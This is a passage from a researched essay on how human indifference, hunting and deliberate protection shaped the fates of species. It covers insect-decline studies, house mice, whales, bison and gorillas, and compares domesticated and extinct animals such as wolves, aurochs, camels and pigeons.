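Other species survived because people had no use for the ground they lived on. *Solanum lycopersicoides*, a wild relative of the tomato, can't tolerate farming, and Lord and colleagues note that it now grows only on undisturbed land at high altitude. That protection lasts only until someone finds a use for the place, as with the snails at deep-sea vents, which live on metal deposits that mining companies now want.

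Small size helps soil animals survive farming. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil holds about 440 quintillion nematodes (tiny roundworms), or more than 50 billion for each person. A nematode lives in the film of water inside a soil pore, and a plough can turn the soil over without crushing it. The same plough cuts up earthworms or leaves them on the surface for gulls to eat. When Maria Tsiafouli and colleagues compared European soils in 2015, they found that intensive farming reduced the larger soil animals most. But a small animal can also have a small range. Zoologists know the Lake Pedder earthworm of Tasmania from one specimen, collected in 1971, shortly before engineers flooded the lake for hydroelectric power.

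Small size and large numbers protect ants. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the world has about 20 quadrillion ants and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. Builders pave over nests without considering the ants, but this hardly affects a common species with millions of colonies.

Individual species can still decline, however large the total. In 2025 Cong Liu and colleagues used DNA from museum collections to trace the history of Fiji's ants, and found that 79% of the species living only there had declined. The declines began after people first settled the islands about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the past 300, while ants that people had accidentally introduced increased. In Berlin, 98 of 664 species of bees, wasps and ants are gone, according to lists compiled by Keinath and colleagues. Introduced species probably cause some of these losses unnoticed.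 *Meta-analysis reveals negative but highly variable impacts of invasive alien species* (2026) found 31% fewer insects where invasive species were present, across four insect groups including the one that contains ants, though results varied greatly between sites.

### Mice, sparrows and coyotes

The evidence that house mice gained from people is unusually good, because archaeologists can identify the mice by their teeth. The Natufians, hunter-gatherers of the Levant, began to stay in one place for long periods about 15,000 years ago, some 3,000 years before anyone farmed. In *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (2017), Lior Weissbrod, Thomas Cucchi and colleagues used the shape of fossil molars to tell house mice from a wild relative, the short-tailed mouse.

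In long-lived settlements, house mice took over and the short-tailed mice nearly disappeared. Then the climate turned cold and dry, people moved around more, and the short-tailed mice came back and displaced the house mice. By the last phase of Natufian culture people had settled again, and house mice made up about 80% of the mice at Ain Mallaha, a site in the Jordan Valley.

The cold and drought might have favoured the short-tailed mouse regardless of what people were doing. To check, the researchers trapped mice in and around the villages of Maasai herders in Kenya, who move with the seasons. Two species of spiny mouse live there. They were about equally common around the settlements, but one of them made up 87% of the catch inside the houses (Bittel 2017, *Humans 'Domesticated' Mice 15,000 Years Ago*). The climate was the same for both species, so the houses must have made the difference.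 Weissbrod told Gizmodo that the herders are indifferent to the mice.

Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, examined 829 mouse remains from 43 archaeological contexts. They found house mice only at the largest and longest-lived Natufian sites, which offered stored food, steadier temperatures and fewer predators. Smaller camps had only the native mouse. After farming began, house mice spread through the villages of the Near East and reached Cyprus as stowaways by about 10,800 years ago.

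House mice did not follow the first farmers into Europe. The early farming villages of Greece and the northern Balkans were small and had no communal grain stores, and native mice already lived in them. House mice reached eastern Europe about 6,500 years ago and the Aegean about 4,000 years ago, as towns and trade grew. Archaeologists found a house mouse jaw in the cargo of a Bronze Age ship that sank off the coast of Turkey.

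House mice did so well that people eventually stopped ignoring them. Weissbrod thinks they became a serious pest only when people began farming and had harvests to lose. People have trapped and poisoned them ever since, and have also bred some as pets and laboratory animals.

Species that live off people also face the risk that the people will leave. The Scottish islands of St Kilda had their own form of house mouse, which died out within a few years of the last islanders' departure in 1930. The islands' field mice, which didn't depend on houses, are still there.

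Smaller changes in how people live have harmed house sparrows, though no one was trying to get rid of them. The birds declined in many cities in the early twentieth century as cars replaced horses, because they had eaten grain from the horses' spilled feed and droppings. Fiona Burns and colleagues estimated in 2021 that Europe had lost about 247 million house sparrows since 1980, or half the population. Researchers suspect tidier farms, a shortage of insects for the chicks and fewer roof gaps to nest in, but haven't settled on a cause.

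Coyotes gained mainly because people killed wolves, which kill coyotes. After ranchers and government hunters had removed wolves from most of the United States, coyotes spread from the west to nearly the whole continent. Farmers helped by clearing forests. American government hunters still shoot, trap and poison tens of thousands of coyotes a year, but coyotes breed fast, and Guy Connolly and William Longhurst calculated in 1975 that a population could survive losing about 70% of its members every year.

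Avoiding people also helps. Lord and colleagues describe coyotes that spend the day where few people live and cross busier areas at night. Coyotes that turn to eating pets or pet food tend to be in poor health, and people are more likely to kill them.

### When indifference became harmful

People can harm a species they have no interest in once their equipment reaches its habitat. Nobody fished the underwater mountains off Australia and New Zealand until the 1970s, when trawlers arrived for the orange roughy, a fish that can live for more than a century. They soon depleted several of its populations. Their nets also tore away cold-water corals, some of them hundreds of years old, and left mostly bare rock on the heavily fished peaks.

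The vultures of South Asia had done well around people. Hindu farmers mostly don't eat beef, so dead cattle fed millions of birds, and the white-rumped vulture may have been the most common large bird of prey in the world. In the 1990s farmers began giving their cattle diclofenac, a cheap painkiller. It causes kidney failure in vultures that eat treated carcasses, and within about fifteen years more than 99% of India's white-rumped vultures were gone. Farmers had good reason to want vultures around to clear away carcasses, but nobody knew the drug was killing them until Lindsay Oaks and colleagues identified it as the cause in 2004.

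Growth in human activity can have the same effect without any new product. Keinath and colleagues found that Berlin lost an average of 3.6 species a year in the nineteenth century and 9.6 a year in the twentieth, as the city grew to more than four million people. Better records may explain some of the increase in losses.

Switzerland has a longer and more detailed record for insects. In *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century*, Neff, Bollmann and colleagues (2026) used 1.2 million sightings to estimate how many species of butterflies and of beetles that need dead wood lived in each five-kilometre square from 1930 to 2021. The number of butterfly species fell fastest in the 1950s and kept falling until the 1980s. By 2021 it was still about an eighth lower than in 1930. Specialist butterflies, which live in only a few kinds of habitat, declined by 41%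 over the whole period.

The losses were worst where tractors were replacing older methods. Tractors came with bigger fields, faster mowers, and more fertiliser and pesticide. Swiss farmers had cut hay in meadows full of butterflies for centuries, and they probably cared no less about butterflies in 1960 than in 1930. The link between tractors and the losses is a correlation, but the timing and location fit.

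### The dispute over insect decline

Most people first heard from a study of German nature reserves that insects might be disappearing. Entomologists from a Krefeld society had set Malaise traps, tents of netting that funnel flying insects into a bottle of alcohol, at 63 protected sites between 1989 and 2016. Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues (2017), in *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years*, found that the weight of insects caught had fallen by 76%, and that changes in weather, habitat and nearby land use did not explain the decline.

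The main weakness is that the society trapped at 37 of the 63 sites in only one year, partly because repeated trapping could reduce the insects. The trend therefore comes largely from comparing different places at different times. Weight is also a rough measure. *Are Findings of Key Insect Metrics Generalizable Across Different Taxa* (2025) points out that flies dominate these catches, so a lighter catch may reflect fewer flies and be a poor guide to beetles or bees.

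A 2019 review by Francisco Sánchez-Bayo and Kris Wyckhuys went further and concluded that 40% of the world's insect species could die out within decades. Because they had searched for papers that mentioned declines, they were bound to find them. In a reply, *Worldwide insect declines*, other conservation scientists accepted that many populations were shrinking but argued that the review was not evidence of a global trend.

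Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2023) give a better estimate in *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss*. They pooled 106 long-term surveys of land insects and spiders at 923 sites, whether or not the surveys had found a decline. Total numbers fell by about 1.5% a year, or 14% a decade, compared with about 9% a decade in an earlier global synthesis. Most of the surveys were from Europe and North America, and those from elsewhere showed no trend, probably because there were too few.

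The insect species that were most common at the start of these surveys declined fastest, even after the researchers corrected for the chance that a survey had begun in an unusually good year. The corn aphid, a pest, had one of the steepest declines even though it can produce a new generation in little more than a week.

A study's starting date can reverse its result. If Neff and colleagues had looked at only the past four decades, they would have reported a 6.5% rise in Swiss butterfly species instead of a 12% fall over ninety years. Weather radar shows no overall change in flying insects in the United States in recent years, though there were fewer over areas that had warmed. The main losses may have come before the data begin, according to *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* (2025).

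Starting from a high first year can exaggerate a decline in the same way. *Arthropod species loss underpins biomass declines* (2025) recalculated the trends from two German research programmes so that they depended less on the first year. The estimated yearly loss of arthropod biomass was 5.1% in one programme and 0.5% in the other, compared with roughly 7% in earlier studies.

Human observers also introduce errors. In a correction to their study of British farmland, Mancini, Cooke and colleagues (2024) withdrew a reported increase in ladybirds. A new field guide published in 2017 had taught people to recognise the less conspicuous species, so they recorded more of them.

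Insects have not declined everywhere. *Stability in the face of global decline* (2026) followed insects and their relatives in native forest in the Azores for 20 years and found them stable. Freshwater insects have increased in European streams but declined sharply in American ones.

*Global insect decline is the result of wilful political failure* (2022) argues that the evidence is already strong enough to act on. That is reasonable for land insects in much of Europe and North America, where surveys using different methods mostly show declines, though their estimates of the size differ. The evidence doesn't support any single global figure.

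The causes are less certain than the decline. In the American Midwest, insecticides are among the factors most closely associated with butterfly losses, especially neonicotinoids, which manufacturers apply to crop seeds. Crocker (2026) cautions in *Ecological dark matter* that this evidence is still a correlation. Better evidence is hard to get because US national estimates of pesticide use have left out treated seeds since 2014.

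Most insects live in the tropics, where there are very few long-term surveys. Crocker reports that those few generally show declines. Warming reaches even uncut forest, and tropical insects already live close to the highest temperatures they can stand. Paul's *Millions of insect species remain undiscovered despite global decline* describes a new estimate of 14.2 to 20.3 million insect species, which implies that biologists have named fewer than one in ten.

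## When humans chose to protect other species

People cannot deliberately save an insect species that nobody has identified, and they have mostly protected large, familiar animals, usually only after killing nearly all of them. The best-known examples are the American bison, the great whales and the mountain gorilla. Concern for the animals was a possible motive in each case, but tourist income, prestige and the collapse of the industry that had hunted them may have mattered as much.

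### The bison

Nobody organised a rescue of the bison until the hide hunters had gone out of business. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Did Theodore Roosevelt Save the Bison?*, an 1889 census by William Hornaday, a naturalist who later ran the Bronx Zoo, found 1,091 bison. Hornaday had shot some of the last wild ones himself for a museum display, and Roosevelt had killed his first in 1883. Ernest Baynes, a young naturalist, later wrote to Roosevelt, by then president, about restoring the herds, and in 1905 Roosevelt and Hornaday helped found the American Bison Society. According to *Bison*, by the Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, the Bison Society shipped 15 bison from the Bronx to a new federal refuge in 1907. It later raised a little over $10,000 from the public to stock another refuge in Montana.

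The sums were small partly because other people suffered the larger losses. The Montana refuge took land from the Flathead Reservation that the tribes had not agreed to give up, and Congress did not return it until 2020. People on the reservation had also done much to save the bison. In the 1870s a Native hunter brought a few calves there, and two ranchers, Michel Pablo and Charles Allard, built them into one of the largest surviving herds. When Pablo lost his grazing land and Congress would not buy the animals, he sold about 700 of them to Canada.

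Ranchers kept bison partly out of sentiment and partly to sell them or cross them with cattle. The Buffalo Bill Center of the West (2015) estimated that about 260,000 bison were alive, more than 80% of them on private land. But Outdoor Life (2013) reports that zoos and ranchers had bred the survivors with cattle, that many states class bison as livestock, and that conservationists call bison the "left-behind" species. The IUCN counts only about 12,000 mature bison in herds it considers wild.

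The society's founders had no business interest in bison and acted out of concern for the animals and national pride. Tourism played little part. Hardly anyone had to give up income to protect bison, because the hide trade had ended and cattle already occupied the plains.

### The whales

On 23 July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, all but one of the eight countries with whaling industries voted against the ban. The commission had begun as an organisation of whaling countries, but conservation groups had encouraged non-whaling countries to join.

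The economists Schneider and Pearce (2005) argue in *Did regulation save the whales?* that the ban on commercial whaling mostly confirmed a decline that had already happened. The world catch peaked at 66,026 whales in the 1961–62 season and then fell. Whaling quotas seem to have been too high to restrain the fleets, which consistently failed to fill them after 1962, although Antarctic catches had followed the quotas closely after the Second World War.

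Schneider and Pearce modelled whale catches between the early 1950s and the 1970s to test the effects of whale numbers, the price of whale oil and its substitutes, incomes in the whaling countries, environmental campaigning and regulation. Whale numbers and incomes mattered most, and regulation had very little effect. Schneider and Pearce suggest that people buy more whale products as their incomes first rise, but prefer to keep whales alive once their incomes pass a certain level.

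The whales could not have recovered unless demand also fell, because under open access, whalers driven off by scarcity return as soon as hunting is profitable again. In the earlier example, halving the price of a whale to $5,000 would double the break-even population from 10,000 to 20,000. Demand fell as vegetable oils replaced whale oil in soap and margarine. Japan's consumption of whale meat also fell, from 226,000 tons in 1962 to 3,000 in 2017, according to WWF's *International commercial whaling ban at 40* (2026).

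Schneider and Pearce's model ends before the moratorium, however, so it cannot measure the ban's effect. Incomes and public concern for whales also rose during the same years, and a regression on about two decades of data can't cleanly separate their effects.

Species-by-species bans came before the general one. Bamford, Kelly and colleagues, in *The recovery of Antarctica's giants*, give these figures for the Southern Hemisphere.

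| Whale | Before whaling | Lowest estimate | Protected from | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 112,000–198,000 | about 6,600 | mid-1960s | 97,000 (2015) |
| Southern right | 53,000–76,000 | 400 | 1935 | 12,000 (2009) |
| Antarctic blue | 256,000 | 395 | mid-1960s | 2,280 (1998) |
| Fin | 325,000 | 3,250–6,500 | 1976 | none |

Soviet ships illegally killed about 48,000 humpbacks after protection began, but the species still recovered. WWF reports that humpbacks off eastern Australia increased from just over 100 in 1963 to about 50,000. The earlier bans probably did more for these species than the moratorium. The moratorium mainly protected the smaller minke whale, which was still plentiful, and stopped whalers from returning once the larger species had recovered.

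Some countries still want to revive commercial whaling. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a path towards commercial hunting, but the resolution was no longer under consideration by the last day, according to Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. Norway, Iceland and Japan are the only countries to have hunted commercially since the late 1980s. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says Norway alone kills more than 500 minke whales a year.

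Public concern led to the 1982 vote to ban commercial whaling, but the ban met little resistance because the industry had already shrunk. The United States had closed its last whaling station in 1971 and Australia in 1978, so both had almost nothing to lose by voting for it. Whale watching became a large business mostly after the vote.

### The mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest in central Africa, one in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the other at Bwindi in Uganda. By 1981 the Virunga population had fallen to about 250. Poachers had set snares throughout the forest, and Rwanda's government had turned about 40% of its gorilla park over to farmers growing pyrethrum, a flower used in insecticide.

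The American zoologist Dian Fossey had been drawing the world's attention to the gorillas since the late 1960s, and her patrols destroyed snares. But the government still had reasons to want the land, and in the late 1970s officials planned to clear more of the park for cattle. Two American researchers, Bill Weber and Amy Vedder, persuaded them to try tourism instead. Rwanda now charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla group and reported earning about $200 million from gorilla tourism in 2024.

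*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared gorilla groups habituated to people with groups that were not, using records from 1967 to 2008. Both had ordinary protection, such as patrols. Each habituated group also had its own guards all day, and vets treated its members for snare wounds and lung infections. The habituated groups grew by 4.1% a year, while the others shrank by 0.7%. Veterinary care could explain up to 40% of the difference, and better protection from poachers probably explained most of the rest. Wardens did not choose the habituated groups at random, so where the animals lived may explain some of the gap.

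The latest published counts are 604 gorillas in the Virungas, from 2015–16, and 459 at Bwindi, from 2018. The population has grown but the forest has not, so groups now encounter each other more often, up to six times as often in some areas according to *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*. Males and infants die when the groups fight.

Tourist money seems to have mattered more for the gorillas than for bison or whales, because it gave a poor government a reason to leave the forest standing. It was not their only protection, since most of the gorillas survived when war and genocide stopped tourism in the 1990s. Rangers in Congo kept patrolling, often unpaid. More than 200 rangers have died in Congo's Virunga National Park over its history. The Batwa, hunter-gatherers who had lived in Bwindi and the neighbouring forest of Mgahinga, lost their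 homes when Uganda made both forests national parks in 1991.

### What conservation achieves

Famous rescues could be lucky exceptions, so researchers have tried to estimate what conservation achieves overall. This is difficult because they need to know what would have happened without it.

In 2021 Friederike Bolam and colleagues listed birds and mammals that had come close to extinction, gathered what was known about each one's numbers, threats and protection, and asked a panel of specialists to estimate the chance that it would have died out if nobody had acted. They concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions between 1993 and 2020. Ten birds and five mammals did die out, or probably did, so without conservation the extinction rate would have been about three to four times as high. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls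 this almost certainly an underestimate, because the researchers counted only clear cases. But the estimate relies on expert opinion, and specialists who work in conservation may overrate its effects.

In *Inevitable fates?* (2026), Smith, Ewen and colleagues examined what happened to 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 wild animals at some point since 1950. Of the 51 that received direct help, such as predator control or captive breeding, 31 recovered to at least 100 animals and six died out. Of the 90 that did not, two recovered and 33 died out. Recovery typically took 18 years. The Mauritius kestrel came back from four wild birds. Laws and park boundaries alone were not associated with recovery.

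Conservationists may have picked the easier cases, which would exaggerate the benefit. Smith and colleagues compared the kinds of threat that species faced and found no sign that these had determined which species got help. Some of the neglected species may also never have been as rare as the records suggest, but removing up to half of the doubtful ones did not change the result.

The best evidence on conservation in general comes from comparing places or populations with and without it. Penny Langhammer and colleagues pooled 186 studies containing 665 such trials in a 2024 paper in *Science*. Conservation helped in about two-thirds of the trials. Biodiversity improved in 45%, and in another 21% it declined less than it would have without action. Mongabay reports that the largest measured benefits came from programmes on islands, where removing introduced predators can solve most of the problem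 at once. Trials that researchers set up and publish are probably better run than ordinary projects, which may therefore succeed less often.

These successes are small compared with the losses. Between 1980 and 2008, 928 land vertebrate species changed Red List category because their risk of extinction had changed, and only 68 of them moved to a safer category, according to *Measuring trends in extinction risk*. Conservation was responsible for all but four of those improvements.

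### Who gets the money

*Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University, estimated that the world spent $124 to 143 billion a year on biodiversity and would need $722 to 967 billion a year by 2030. Most of the shortfall is the cost of changing how people farm, fish and log. Preventing extinctions alone would be much cheaper. In 2012 Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that improving the status of every threatened species would cost $3.4 to 4.8 billion a year, not counting the far larger cost of protecting and managing sites. Funding for threatened birds was about 12% of what was needed.

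Conservation money is also unevenly divided. Benoit Guénard and colleagues reported in 2025 on some 14,600 projects for particular species, worth almost $2 billion over 25 years. Vertebrates received 83% of the money, plants and invertebrates about 7% each, and fungi and algae almost nothing. Only about 6% of threatened species received any, while 29% of the money went to species in no danger.

British results follow the same pattern. In *Agricultural Management and Climatic Change Are the Major Drivers of Biodiversity Change*, vertebrates accounted for 71% of the impact of conservation measures on the species reviewed, insects for 18% and plants for 11%. Official priority species were about a third of those reviewed but accounted for 62% of the impact.

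Fundraisers defend spending on large, attractive animals by arguing that protecting their habitat also protects less popular species. The gorillas' forest does shelter thousands of other species. Captive breeding and veterinary care do not protect other species in this way, and the condor's keepers may have wiped out a louse that lived on the birds.

### Before modern conservation

Some peoples protected animals long before there were conservation societies. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts carved on pillars that forbade killing parrots, bats, tortoises, squirrels and other animals. The list ended with all four-footed animals that were neither useful nor edible, which hunters had little reason to kill. Jains avoid harming any animal and have run shelters for sick and unwanted ones for centuries.

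The Bishnoi, a religious community founded in the Rajasthan desert in the late fifteenth century, forbid killing animals and cutting down green trees. By their account, 363 of them died in 1730 trying to stop a maharaja's men from cutting their trees. Antelope still graze close to Bishnoi villages, and villagers have chased down poachers and taken them to court.

Rulers protected animals for prestige. The kings of Poland kept the last aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, as royal game, and excused local villagers from other dues in return for their work looking after the animals. Gamekeepers counted 38 in 1564, and the last one died in 1627. China's emperors kept Père David's deer in their hunting park near Beijing after it had disappeared from the wild. Flood and war later destroyed that herd, and the species survived only because Europeans had taken some of the deer to their own parks.

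Taboos also protected animals, usually as long as the people who held them controlled access to the animals. Johan Colding and Carl Folke examined 70 taboos on particular species in 1997 and found that about 30% covered animals the IUCN listed as threatened. In southern Madagascar, local peoples would not eat the radiated tortoise, but outsiders who did not share the taboo collected the tortoises for meat and the pet trade. The species is now critically endangered.

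### Late protection at other people's expense

Protection came late for many species besides the bison and the whales. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, who work for a group that campaigns for the law, estimate that it has prevented about 291 extinctions. They also report that 71 species were last seen before the law protected them. In Smith and colleagues' study, about six in ten species had already fallen below 50 animals when direct help started, counting only species for which the dates of both events are known. The sample leaves out species that people protected early enough to keep above 50, so it cannot show how rare early protection is.

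Rarity helps to explain why people were slow to protect other species, because it draws attention to an animal and weakens the industry that would otherwise object. Protection came earlier where there was hardly any industry to object. In 1964 the Antarctic Treaty countries agreed to ban killing native birds and mammals on the continent without a permit, when penguins were still abundant and nobody made a living from them. The Antarctic minke whale was protected even though whalers were still hunting it profitably and it probably numbered more than 500,000 when the moratorium on commercial whaling began. It benefited from a campaign on behalf of rarer whales.

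Protecting the North Atlantic right whale was cheap at first but has become expensive. Ending the hunt in 1935 cost little, because whalers had left so few whales. Fewer than 400 remain today, and the International Whaling Commission names fishing gear and ship strikes as the main threats. Safer gear would cost American lobster fishers money, and in December 2022 Congress postponed new rules on it until the end of 2028. The commission estimates that nets and lines kill more than 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises a year, according to Mongabay (2026). That is more than four times the whaling fleets' largest annual catch, although most of the animals are much smaller. There is no general ban on that gear like the one on whaling.

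The Bishnoi are a real exception because they made the sacrifices themselves. The gorillas' rangers did too, but the donors and tourists who paid for their work did not share the danger. The protection of European wolves is more typical, since governments acted largely with the support of people who own no sheep. By 2023 the European Union had more than 20,000 wolves, which killed about 65,000 farm animals a year. In 2025, after pressure from farmers, it reduced the wolf's legal protection.

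## The conditions compared across matched species

The wolves that European governments came to protect belong to the same species as the dogs that guard sheep from them, so no trait that all wolves share can explain why the two fared so differently. Eight conditions recur in the histories of animals that people bred, exterminated or ignored:

- whether the animal was worth more alive than dead
- whether people could manage it in captivity
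- how fast it bred
- what it cost to reach the last ones
- whether it competed with people for land or food
- how large its range was
- whether people noticed its decline
- whether they cared

The table compares these conditions with the fates of eleven species. One of them, the scaly-foot snail, lives only at a few hot springs on the floor of the Indian Ocean, where biologists found it in 2001 and where companies hope to mine metal. The entries describe each species in the wild during the period when its dealings with people mattered most, and many are matters of judgement. "Cheap" means that people could reach the last animals at little extra expense, sometimes because something else already covered the cost of the trip.

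| Species | Worth more alive? | Manageable in captivity? | Breeding | Reaching the last ones | Rival for land or food? | Range | Did people notice and care? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf | perhaps, as a pup to raise | pups only | fairly fast | costly in remote country | yes, game and livestock | vast | noticed, cared late | became the dog; wiped out in some regions, now returning |
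| Aurochs | yes, as breeding stock | with difficulty | slow | cheap, in a few forests | yes, pasture | vast | noticed, kings cared | became cattle; wild form extinct |
| Dromedary | yes, for milk and transport | yes | slow | cheap, near one coast | little | small | no sign of either | livestock; wild form extinct |
| Rock dove | yes, for its young | yes | fast | costly | a little grain | vast | rarely | livestock, pet and city bird |
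| Passenger pigeon | no | briefly, in small flocks | slow | cheap, in colonies | yes, forest | large | noticed late, few cared | extinct |
| Brown rat | seldom | yes | very fast | costly, except on islands | yes, stored food | vast | noticed, wanted fewer | pest, pet and laboratory animal |
| Steller's sea cow | no | no | slow | cheap, because furs paid | no | tiny | one man complained | extinct |
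| Antarctic blue whale | only to an owner | no | slow | cheap, because fin whales paid | no | vast | noticed, cared late | nearly exterminated, then protected |
| Rocky Mountain locust | no | not tried | very fast | cheap, between swarms | yes, crops | tiny between swarms | no | extinct |
| Condor louse | no | not tried | fast | cheap, on a few birds | no | tiny | no | extinct |
| Scaly-foot snail | no | barely | unknown | cheap, once mining starts | yes, metal ore | tiny | noticed early, some care | alive, endangered |

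No single column matches the outcomes. Pairs of similar animals make a better test, because several conditions are the same for both.

### Wolves, aurochs and their descendants

By Diamond's standards the wolf was a poor candidate for domestication. It eats meat, can kill a person and hunts the same game as people, yet it was the first animal they domesticated. Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, tested 216 dog and wolf remains. The oldest dog they could confirm by DNA lived 14,200 years ago at Kesslerloch, a cave in Switzerland. They also identified 62 wolf bones from the cave, though several may belong to the same wolf. Later hunter-gatherer settlements in northern Europe also contain both animals, and the researchers think the people there hunted the wolves, so the same communities probably lived with dogs and killed wolves.

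Nobody knows where dogs split from wolves or which people were involved. *A new future for dog breeding* gives two objections to the idea that wolves domesticated themselves by scavenging around camps. Ice Age hunters probably left too little waste to feed a population of wolves, and they would have been unlikely to let strange wolves so close to their families. Galton's idea that people raised wolf pups avoids both problems, but it requires captive wolves to have bred for many generations while the fiercer ones left or died.

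Livestock widened the gap between dogs and wolves, because wolves preyed on herds and dogs helped shepherds to protect them. People killed wolves for this until the species had lost about 30% of its range, according to *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland*, and it disappeared from Ireland, Britain and Japan. In Wisconsin, bounties and unregulated hunting began in 1839 and had removed every wolf by 1960. Wolves began to return in 1975, a year after they gained federal protection, according to *Effects of lethal management on gray wolf pack persistence and reproduction*. Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimated that Europe had 58% more wolves in 2022 than a decade earlier. Even so, the world has between 700 million and a billion dogs, several thousand for every wolf.

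The aurochs died out even though it once lived across nearly all of Eurasia and in North Africa, according to *Population dynamic of the extinct European aurochs*. Cattle and aurochs were essentially two forms of one species and lived side by side in central Europe for about 7,000 years, according to *Late History of Cattle Breeds in Central Europe*. By the textbook definition, then, the species survives in enormous numbers as cattle, and only its wild form is extinct. Goats, pigs and sheep, by contrast, still have wild populations.

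Once people had cattle, a living aurochs was of little use to a farmer, and it ate grass his cows needed. The wisent, or European bison, was about the same size, also lived in herds and also had royal protection in Poland. But while aurochs depended heavily on grass and open ground, wisents also ate leaves and twigs, so they could live in forest, where people seldom met them. Between 1000 and 1400, forest shrank from about 46% to 25% of Poland's usable land, but the new open country was farmland full of cattle. Wisents outlasted aurochs in the wild by almost 300 years.

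Polish place names fit this explanation. About 114 refer to the aurochs and only 22 to the wisent, which suggests people encountered aurochs more often, though aurochs may simply have been more common. The kings' gamekeepers could turn hunters away and put out hay in winter, but they could do much less about cattle, which took the pasture and may have brought disease.

### Camels and pigeons

After the Ice Age, wild dromedaries lived only in Arabia, a small range compared with those of other livestock ancestors, according to Almathen, Charruau and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient and modern DNA reveal dynamics of domestication and cross-continental dispersal*. Burger, Ciani and Faye (2019), in *Old World camels in a modern world*, add that the population dropped suddenly 6,000 to 8,000 years ago, long before anyone kept camels. Bones described in *The history of Old World camelids in the light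 of molecular genetics* show that hunters on the eastern coast were still killing large numbers of wild dromedaries in the second millennium BCE.

People domesticated the dromedary towards the end of that millennium. Almathen and colleagues compared DNA from modern camels with DNA from wild bones up to 7,000 years old, and concluded that herders kept adding wild animals to their herds. At least six wild female lines probably entered the domestic population. The wild dromedary had disappeared by about 2,000 years ago. Herders may have hastened its disappearance by taking animals from the last wild groups, but nobody knows how many they took.

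The dromedary and Steller's sea cow both bred slowly, had small, shrinking ranges, and were heavily hunted. But people could keep dromedaries, and a live one gave milk and carried goods across the desert for years. Without domestication, the dromedary would probably be extinct.

Camels can also lose their value to people. Importers brought 10,000 to 20,000 camels from India to Australia for transport between 1840 and 1907, according to *Feral camels*, a web page from the South Australian government department PIRSA. Motor vehicles replaced them in the 1920s, and many owners turned their animals loose. The page puts the feral population at more than 300,000, while estimates in National Geographic reach a million. Landholders and officials now round up or shoot the camels because they break fences, foul waterholes and compete with cattle.

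Left alone, the camels increase by about 9% a year, doubling in number every eight years. By the same calculation that gave 43% for feral goats, people would have to remove just over 8% of the camels each year to make the herd shrink. But the camels are hard to find, because they can walk more than 70 kilometres in a day and much of inland Australia has hardly any people.

Burger and colleagues report that only 900 to 1,600 wild two-humped camels remain in China and Mongolia. They belong to a separate species, whose line split from that of the domestic Bactrian camel about 1.1 million years ago. Interbreeding with domestic camels now threatens their survival as a separate species, and some herders encourage it because they want strong calves from wild bulls.

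The rock dove and the passenger pigeon were both sociable, seed-eating pigeons of similar size that people liked to eat. People in the Middle East began keeping rock doves at least 5,000 years ago, mainly for the meat of the young. Wild rock doves nest on cliff ledges and will readily nest on ledges in a tower. They fly out to find their own food and return to the same nest, so their owner needs no fence and little grain. A pair lays two eggs at a time and can raise several broods a year, so the owner can eat most of the young every year.

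Passenger pigeons laid one egg, usually once a year, and moved their nesting grounds to wherever acorns and beech nuts were plentiful. A flock might nest hundreds of kilometres away the next spring, so nobody could build a nesting tower for it. People in Milwaukee, Chicago and Cincinnati kept small flocks that produced some young, but these gradually died out. American shooting clubs used passenger pigeons as live targets by the thousand until the supply failed, then turned to domestic pigeons, which breeders could replace.

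The rock dove and the passenger pigeon differed in breeding speed and attachment to one place, but only the passenger pigeon was affected by railways and the felling of American forests. We therefore cannot tell from this pair how much each factor mattered. The wild rock dove has not done especially well either, because feral pigeons, the descendants of escaped domestic birds, interbreed with it. In 2022 William Smith and colleagues reported that rock doves in Scotland's Outer Hebrides still had hardly any domestic ancestry, while those in Orkney were mixing with feral pigeons.

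### One rat, several relationships

Brown rats first came to live among people without being brought in. *The origins of the domesticate brown rat* (Hulme-Beaman, Orton and Cucchi, 2021) traces the earliest secure remains to rubbish heaps 7,000 to 9,000 years old in central or northern China, where farming was then beginning. Ships carried the rats around the world in the 1700s. Writers in France, England, Ireland and Denmark described a new, larger rat that attacked the rats already living there and drove them out.

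People in Japan were breeding rats as pets by 1654. Two breeding manuals, from 1775 and 1787, describe coat colours and patterns that domestic rats still have. From the early 1800s, people in England and France bred rats for a blood sport in which a dog might kill up to 100 in one timed round. Breeders kept the white ones out of the ring to show and to breed from. The London rat catcher Jack Black also bred tame rats from the white and black animals he caught. He sold about 300 to buyers in France.

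A Paris botanical garden set up a rat colony in 1856 to feed its reptiles. In the early 1900s Henry Donaldson, at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, began the first programme to breed uniform strains for research. Geneticists have since examined 25 of the more than 500 laboratory strains and traced all 25 to a single source population. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues therefore think laboratory breeding started with rats that people had already domesticated for other reasons.

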